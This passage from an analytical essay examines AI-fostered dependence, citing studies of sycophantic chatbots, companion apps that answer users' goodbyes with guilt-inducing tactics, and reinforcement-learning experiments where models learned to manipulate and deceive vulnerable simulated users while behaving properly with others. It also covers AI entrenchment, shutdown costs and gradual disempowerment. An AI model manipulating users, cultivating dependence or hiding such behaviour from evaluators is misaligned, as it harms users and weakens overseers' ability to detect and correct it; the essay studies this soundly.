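People have similar incentives. In *Management Entrenchment* (1989), the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that managers favour investments that are worth more under their own management than under anyone else's. Such investments make a manager expensive to replace, which lets him get higher pay and more freedom from the shareholders.

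Suppose a company can build either a factory that is worth 100 whoever runs it, or one designed around the present manager's expertise. The second factory is worth 95 with him and 75 with the best available replacement. The shareholders should want the first factory. The manager may prefer the second, because he could ask for up to 20 in extra pay before the shareholders would gain by replacing him. That 20 is the shareholders' withdrawal loss, which he would have created by making their alternative worse.

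An AI that writes a company's software could do the same by producing code that no other system or programmer can easily maintain. A manager gains from keeping his job because he draws a salary, but the AI gains only if its reward depends on the company continuing to use it. In either case, the owners can find the problem without knowing the motive, by asking another manager what the factory would be worth to him or asking another programmer to change the code.

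The manager in this theory acts deliberately, but an AI product could come to encourage dependence in other ways. The closest match to Oberman's adviser, which accepts a lower reward now for a higher one later, would be a model that plans to make users dependent. Training could have the same effect on a model that never plans beyond its current reply, if users give high ratings to replies that happen to build reliance. A company could also, for commercial reasons, design a product that users find hard to leave.

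### Flattery and the wish to return

*Sycophancy* is excessive agreement with the user. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of its effects. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, on topics chosen because uncritical support could do harm.

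Participants were still more inclined to ask close friends and family for advice than to ask the AI, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. Participants in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their real-life social contact (5.51, against 5.70 in the neutral group), although they spent no less time with other people. This is a small example of how dependence can grow when people have the same friends but find talking to them slightly less satisfying.

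The AI kept no memory of previous conversations, yet participants felt more understood by it as the weeks passed. Wiping an AI's memory may therefore leave the person's attachment intact, whereas Oberman's reset erases both the memory and the attachment.

In a separate experiment, 500 people talked briefly to all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

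*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. On average, the models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 internet forum posts where the forum's members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

In a further experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the relationship with the other person in the conflict. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers partly to people's stated willingness to use the model again after one conversation, and nobody checked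 whether they would have come back.

Oberman assumes that the adviser loses some approval when it cultivates, which is why it needs patience, but in this experiment the flattering replies earned more approval straight away. If c is negative, the adviser gains by cultivating at any level of patience, and a reset doesn't remove the incentive because the gain is immediate.

### Companion apps at the moment of leaving

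AI companion apps offer conversation with a simulated friend or partner. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that often expressed needs of their own. One companion constantly asked its user to reassure it of her love. Users said they felt obliged to look after the companion and under pressure to stay or come back. In Emerson's theory, you have power over someone who needs you. A user who only believes the companion needs her feels the obligation without gaining any power. Accounts like these can't show how common the experience is.

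De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured how often six widely used apps try to keep a user who says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges. The apps answered 37% of 1,200 goodbyes with one of six manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something she would miss. Five of the six apps did this, according to a review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

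De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative messages at the goodbye increased engagement afterwards by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, not enjoyment. The same messages also made people more likely to say they would quit the app and criticise it to others. So the tactics can prolong a conversation while making the user less likely to return, which works against lasting dependence.

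The apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so their owners have an interest in longer conversations. But the audit recorded only what the apps wrote, not why. A designer may have asked for clinging replies, training may have rewarded them, or the model may have been imitating lovers in the fiction it was trained on.

### Trials that last for weeks

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether attachment grows with use. In it, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They also varied whether people discussed personal matters or politics,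 and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations.

| Measure (0 to 100 scale) | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found it, first session | +11 |
| How engaging people found it, twentieth session | +4 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance, such as acting on its advice | +2.7 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The warm versions lost most of their extra appeal, but people were sadder to stop using them. They had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. A moderately warm version had the strongest effects, and the average model released in 2025 was a little less warm. Discussing personal matters raised reliance by 8.6 points, three times as much as the AI's warmth did. Memory of past conversations had little effect on most outcomes.

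Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. But they sorted people into four groups by whether wanting and liking each rose or fell, and chance alone would put about a quarter in each. The difference between the warm and cold versions is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version, about one more showed the pattern than would have with a cold one.

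Other results are mixed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a randomised study of loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the conditions that the researchers assigned over four weeks made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent. That may be because lonely people use chatbots more. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites a study in which attachment rose after five weeks of social and emotional use but dependence didn't. The review of companion apps describes a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

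*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. If the companion caused the loss of contact, these users were losing the people they could have turned to instead. But the study didn't assign anyone to use the app, and nearly two thirds of the original users never answered the second survey. About a quarter of those who did (108) had stopped using chatbots altogether, so they had been able to leave.

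### Training on users' approval

Developers commonly train models on people's judgments of individual replies. Kirk and colleagues point out that a warm, relationship-seeking AI is most appealing when people judge it this way. In their trial, first-session ratings would have overstated its long-run appeal nearly threefold.

Sharma and colleagues looked for this pressure in real feedback on Claude. Conversations that they judged to have moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. They also tested a *preference model*, a program that scores replies during training, which had itself been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to distort. These findings are the closest evidence for Oberman's assumption that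 deferential users give higher ratings. However, the study measured potential for distortion, not reliance itself, and Sharma and colleagues allow that some people may simply want to defer.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models by reinforcement learning to earn approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who tested such a model on a random sample of users could easily miss the problem. But the researchers decided which simulated users would reward manipulation, so the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, not how often it does so with real users.

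### Telling the three explanations apart

Of the three explanations, pressure from training has the best support. People rate flattering replies highly and choose the systems that give them, and training on approval can teach a model to exploit this preference. Evidence from a commercial model is still missing. A developer could provide it by training two copies of the same model, one with user ratings and one without, and comparing how much users came to rely on each.

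Companies have a commercial interest in keeping users, but its effect on design is harder to establish. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to curb sycophancy because it drives engagement. That would explain why a company leaves sycophancy alone, but it wouldn't show that the company asked for it. Design documents, or records of which version of an app a company kept after testing, would show whether it chose to make leaving harder.

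None of these studies shows a model planning to make people depend on it, but they weren't designed to detect a plan, so this is only weak evidence that no model has one. Oberman's model suggests a test in which researchers tell an AI model either that it will talk to the same person for a year or that this is their last conversation, and keep everything else the same. A planning model should cultivate more when it expects a year of conversations, while a model that flatters out of habit should flatter about as much in both cases.

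Whether the three explanations stay separate may depend on the feedback a developer uses. Training a model on how satisfied users were after a month would probably weaken the pressure towards warmth, since Kirk and colleagues found that most of its extra appeal wore off. Training it on whether users came back after a month would instead reward the attachment that remained. The company's interest in returning customers would then become the model's training signal, and a model that learned to plan for that reward would plan as far ahead as Oberman's adviser needs to.

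## Whether depending on a well-aligned AI is a safety problem

An AI is *well aligned* if it reliably pursues what the people it serves want, even when nobody is checking. Oberman's adviser fails this test because it gives up some helpfulness to make people rely on it. Suppose the AI at the waterworks is well aligned and would never stop the pumps to win a favour. With the manual plant closed, the town would still lose 10 a week if the pumps did stop. People who write about AI disagree about whether this dependence is a safety problem.

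### The case that dependence is harmless

Most people depend on electricity more than the town depends on its AI, and electricity lets them do far more than they could without it. Someone with type 1 diabetes would die without insulin, and having it lets her plan a career. A withdrawal loss is what people would lose if the thing they depend on were taken away, and on this view the loss doesn't matter if that won't happen. A town that is sure of its AI would therefore gain nothing from the 0.5 a week it would spend on keeping the manual plant.

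*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) offers a way to make this precise, using the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. In that approach, a person's freedom is the set of things she could do and be with the resources she can get, and an AI system counts as one of those resources. By this standard a wheelchair makes its user freer, even if she can't manage without it. But London and Heidari don't count every useful system as assistance, and their model separates assistance from exploitation, domination and unjustified paternalism.

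In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, AI researcher David Krueger says that if everyone uses AI to write all their code, they aren't necessarily disempowered in an important sense, so figures on AI use can't show whether people are losing power. He suggests looking instead for signs such as people being unable to predict what a system will do, or approving its decisions without really checking them. He contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an image generator, whose role is more like a curator's. A commenter adds the example of a piano, which lets people compose in ways they couldn't with their voices alone. A composer may depend on the piano and still be more capable because of it.

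Bales argues that AI systems gaining power does not by itself mean that people lose it. The contrary view assumes that one party's gain in power is always another's loss, which Bales says confuses power over others with power to do things. Power over others always comes at someone's expense, but a researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and her patients can do more too. Instrumental convergence concerns power to do things, so showing that people would lose out takes a further argument.

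Leverage through dependence is power over people, so this reply doesn't remove the concern about it. But Bales counts power over someone as *domination* only if that power is illegitimate. He also distinguishes domination from *incapacitation*, in which people can no longer build a decent life, and *disenfranchisement*, in which humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. A town that gets good water from a well-aligned AI is not incapacitated, and relying on the AI for water doesn't disenfranchise humanity. Whether the AI dominates the town depends on what makes power legitimate.

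The comparison with electricity is limited because people don't rely on the goodwill of power companies. Regulators limit prices, laws oblige companies to supply their customers, and hospitals keep generators because an outage could kill patients. The comparison is a good argument for letting a town depend on an AI under similar rules, with a reserve where the losses would be greatest, but a poor one for dropping those rules on the grounds that the AI is well aligned.

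### An off switch that costs too much to use

Nobody can be sure that an AI is well aligned, and one that is may change with its next update. A town can correct an AI's mistakes only if it can stop the AI without seriously harming itself.

Suppose the council can switch off the AI whenever it likes. An inspector reports that the water tastes odd, and the council has to decide whether to stop the AI's plant for a week while a laboratory tests the water. As in the earlier example, a week of contaminated water would leave the town 50 worse off than a week of good water. If the probability of contamination is p, running the plant for the week has an expected cost of 50p. Stopping costs 1 if the manual plant is open and 10 if it has closed. The council should therefore stop the AI's plant if:

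- p is above 1/50, or 2%, with the manual plant open
- p is above 10/50, or 20%, with the manual plant closed

If p is 15%, a council that has closed its manual plant should let people go on drinking, at an expected loss of 7.5. The switch works, and the AI has done nothing to stop the council from using it, unlike the AI in Heitzig and Potham's model, which might disable its own pause button. But the council would expect to lose more by using the switch than by leaving the AI on. With the manual plant closed, an AI that was less well aligned than it seemed could arouse ten times as much suspicion before it was worth stopping.

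*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes the capacity to prevent a failure from the capacity to recover after one, but notes that the same infrastructure may support both. The manual plant supports both because it supplies water after a failure and lets people stop the AI beforehand with little disruption.

Other infrastructure has the same problem. A city may put off inspecting a bridge because it can't do without the bridge for a month. But AI is a harder case because an AI that has begun to pursue slightly different goals may behave much as it did before, whereas everyone notices a power cut. A developer can also change a model for all its customers in one update, so the same fault could reach all of them on the same day.

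If the AI were perfectly aligned, the only remaining risks would be ordinary breakdowns and other people's interference, and the town could treat it like any other machine. But an aligned AI and a misaligned one might run the pumps identically for years, and a council that couldn't tell them apart would have the same reason to keep its manual plant in both cases.

### Whether a kind supplier can make people less free

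Another argument against dependence, based on Pettit's idea of non-domination, applies even if nothing goes wrong. Oberman also uses this idea. Pettit defines domination as the power to interfere arbitrarily in someone's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the more powerful party to take account of the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A democratic state can tax its citizens without dominating them because they can contest its decisions.

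In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) uses this account to argue against building a *superintelligent* AI, one far more capable than people at almost everything. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had remarked that if we were lucky, such machines might keep us as pets. Sparrow points out that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He considers two ways a friendly AI might avoid dominating us.

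In the first, the AI asks people what they want and listens to their answers. Sparrow replies that a government has to do more than listen. If it fails to convince its citizens, they must be able to stop it and ultimately overthrow it. But writers on superintelligence generally assume that such an AI could defeat any attempt to limit its power.

In the second case, the AI is guaranteed never to want to harm people. Sparrow replies that people would still be unfree if it could harm them whenever it chose to. They would be free only if it *couldn't* act against their interests, perhaps because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could build this into a superintelligence, or that a machine with such limits would count as an agent. Making its goals permanent would also make permanent any mistake its designers had made about people's interests.

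Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that the same reasoning would make it bad for God to exist. A perfectly good God could also interfere in our choices, and we couldn't overthrow him either. Anyone who thinks it would be good for such a God to exist must therefore reject some step of Sparrow's argument. Luck rejects the premise that we should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might rival it. He prefers an AI that could act against human wishes, and would prevent this, to one that couldn't, even though the first AI dominates us.

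He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some uncontrolled power over their children because removing it would deprive the children of more important things, such as intimacy. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* makes a similar point about machines that hold us to higher moral standards than our own, arguing that we aren't always worse off for losing the freedom to behave badly.

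Luck's examples are good evidence that other things can matter more than freedom, but they don't show that people under a benevolent AI lose no freedom, and he doesn't claim that they do. The comparison with parents is imperfect because children grow up, and courts can intervene before they do. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, find Luck's proposal highly problematic if we understand how a super-AI works, and more so if we don't. Luck himself isn't confident that such an AI would be the right kind of agent to hold this power.

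Sparrow's argument is about an AI that nobody could resist. The town can still dismiss the waterworks AI, so it can contest what the AI does. But by dismissing it, the town loses 1 a week while the manual plant is open and 10 a week after the plant closes. Since Pettit thinks domination comes in degrees, a republican could say that the closure brings the town closer to being dominated, because the town would lose more by resisting.

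It is less clear that refusing to supply something counts as interference. A neighbour who stops lending you his ladder doesn't interfere in your choices, but a town's only water supplier arguably does if it turns off the taps. Anyone who thinks that turning off the taps isn't interference can accept Pettit's theory and still deny that the waterworks AI dominates anybody.

This argument isn't specific to AI, since a private water company with no competitors would raise the same worry, but it does hold even if the AI is perfectly aligned, as Sparrow intends. The usual republican remedy is to constrain the powerful party, and Lazar explains why this helps in *Lecture I* (2024). If A has power over B but must follow certain procedures, and B can force A to follow them, then B also has power over A. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) gives more detailed conditions.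 Power should extend no further than its justified purpose requires, and its holders should have the proper authority and follow clear rules known in advance. A town could require all of this of its water supplier, AI or not, provided it could enforce the rules without losing its water supply.

### Who controls the AI

So far the AI has been aligned with the town, but it might be aligned with its owner instead. In that case it would stop the pumps whenever the owner told it to, whereas the human operators of the old plant might have refused. Better alignment would then make the owner's threats more believable.

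According to Lazar, a system very likely has power over someone if it can substantially affect them, could have acted otherwise, and isn't under anyone else's effective control. If its owner effectively controls it, the owner has the power. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about rules built into AI systems. It identifies the people who decide how the AI is aligned as the potential coercers, although they act on users only through the AI. Whether users are actually coerced also depends on background conditions, presumably including whether they have alternatives.

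This makes the problem hard to solve through alignment alone. Suppose the AI is aligned with everyone it affects and would refuse an order to cut off the town. The owner then has little leverage, but only because the AI can overrule him, so by Lazar's test the AI holds the power. Alignment can move the leverage between the owner and the AI, but to reduce it, the town needs an alternative or a way to ensure that nobody can stop the pumps.

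The same is true of people who own pipelines or power stations. AI could differ in *scope*, the share of someone's life that the power covers, and in *concentration*, the number of people subject to it. Lazar thinks power is more worrying when either is greater. A pipeline's owner can withhold only gas, whereas the owner of a widely used model might be able to withhold a town's water, its payroll and half of its medical advice.

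### Decline that nobody intends

Skills and institutions can also decay without any human or AI wanting them to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that small improvements in AI can undermine human influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover. As AI replaces human work and thought, people's explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, weaken. According to *Position*, the conference version of the paper, social systems often stay aligned with what people want because they need people to function, and this less visible protection weakens too.

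Emerson's equations help to explain this second mechanism. Suppose a council would lose 10 a week if its staff went on strike, but only 1 after replacing most of them with AI. By these equations, the staff's power over the council falls from 10 to 1, although they need the council's services as much as ever. The staff's withdrawal loss as residents of the town would not reflect this fall, because what they have lost is the ability to cut somebody else off.

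Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, expects human autonomy to decline even if AI acts in humanity's best interests. As AI makes better decisions than people, people hand over more decisions and lose the skill of deciding. Institutions then come to favour the AI's decisions and resist human ones. He compares the result to a *conservatorship*, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone considered unable to make them well. People could then either decide for themselves and get worse results, or submit to the AI's decisions.

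Krook assumes that no reward could make up for lost autonomy, which defenders of dependence deny. He also assumes that people would find it illogical to make their own decisions when an AI would make better ones. But people who enjoy cooking still cook when they could order a better meal. If people value making their own decisions, an AI aligned with them would leave those decisions to them, or at least warn them about what they were losing. Krook's argument is stronger for organisations, because a company that insists on slower human decisions may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

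*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how such a decline could end in disaster, with many small disruptions weakening society's resilience until a critical event causes a catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. But an early crisis might interrupt that progress and give people a reason and the time to recover their skills.

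People have lost many skills before without disaster. Hardly anyone can now spin thread or navigate by the stars, for example. But earlier machines generally replaced particular skills and left people necessary for other work, including repairing the machines. Gradual disempowerment is a distinctive worry about AI only if AI takes over most of that other work as well. Even perfect alignment might not prevent this, because each AI could serve its own user faithfully while users collectively gave up something that each of them would have wanted to keep.

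Even so, permanent disempowerment is a much stronger claim than decline. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses the term only for cases where people have lost both their influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to get it back.

### Ways of keeping alternatives, and what they cost

The obvious response is *reserve capacity*, such as keeping the manual plant in working order. If the chance of losing the AI for good is 3% a year, as guessed earlier, the plant isn't worth its upkeep of 26 a year. Counting only breakdowns, the chance would have to be at least 26/270, or about 10%, to justify the upkeep.

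But an open plant also reduces the loss from switching off the AI. A council facing a 15% chance of contamination would stop the AI and lose 1 if the plant were open, but would keep the AI running at an expected loss of 7.5 if it were closed. Keeping the plant open therefore reduces the expected loss by 6.5 per scare, and four scares a year would offset its upkeep. A planner who counted only breakdowns would miss this benefit.

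A cheaper reserve would be the land, drawings and spare parts the town needs to rebuild in 5 weeks. At a 3% annual risk, this saves 6.75 a year, but it doesn't help a council that needs to stop the AI this week.

*Retained expertise* requires a smaller sacrifice at the waterworks. If the operators went ten years without practice, their water would be worth 2 a week instead of 9. The town would then lose an extra 210 over a 30-week failure, or an average of 6.3 a year at a 3% annual risk. The town loses 1 for each week the operators practise, because their water is slightly worse than the AI's. Up to six weeks of practice a year would therefore be worthwhile if this kept the operators fully skilled.

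When doctors work without AI to keep up their skills, any harm falls on their patients. Suppose again that doctors find adenomas in 30% of colonoscopies with AI and 28.4% without it. For every hundred examinations they did unaided, they would find adenomas in one or two fewer patients. A hospital might reasonably accept this to protect later patients from a system failure, but the patients whose adenomas are missed are unlikely to be the ones who benefit.

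People who supervise AI systems also need to keep their judgement. Krueger suggests testing whether they merely rubber-stamp the AI's decisions by sending them examples that they ought to flag. This takes little effort, but a commenter on his note warns that it would miss failures of will, such as when a supervisor spots a fault but says nothing because reporting it would create legal liability.

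*Rehearsed transitions*, such as the drills described earlier, need not add to the town's costs, because a week on the manual plant serves as both practice and a rehearsal of the transition. But a company that pays for reserves, practice and drills may lose business to one that doesn't, so a regulator would probably have to require them of both companies.

None of these measures would restore the bargaining power that people lose when institutions no longer need their work. Alternatives may also sometimes make conflict more likely. Bales cites research finding that trade between two countries lowers the risk of war between them, while trade with many countries can raise it because each country relies less on peace with any particular one. By analogy, an AI system that needed people's labour would have a reason to stay on good terms with them, and would lose that reason once it could get the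 work done elsewhere. Sparrow would avoid the problem by halting research that might lead to superintelligence, but that would also mean giving up any good the research might have done.

### Where the positions part

Suppose the town knew for certain that its AI would never fail, change its goals or obey a blackmailer. Keeping the manual plant would still cost 26 a year. Someone who worries only about accidents and misuse would close it and spend the money on the school. Luck could agree, if he were satisfied that the AI was the right kind of agent. A republican could pay the 26 so that the town could refuse the AI and still have a working plant, though a reserve plant would do little against the irresistible AI that Sparrow has in mind. Krook would care more about whether the council still made its own decisions, and Kulveit and colleagues about whether it still needed its citizens.

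Without the certainty, the disagreement is partly about how often AI systems go wrong in ways that people notice too late, and how long it takes to recover a lost skill. If the chance of losing the AI for good were above 10% a year, the defenders of dependence should want the plant too, just to save money. Sparrow and Luck could accept the same figures and still disagree, because Sparrow thinks people who can't resist a benevolent power have already been enslaved, while Luck thinks they may have given up some freedom for a good reason.
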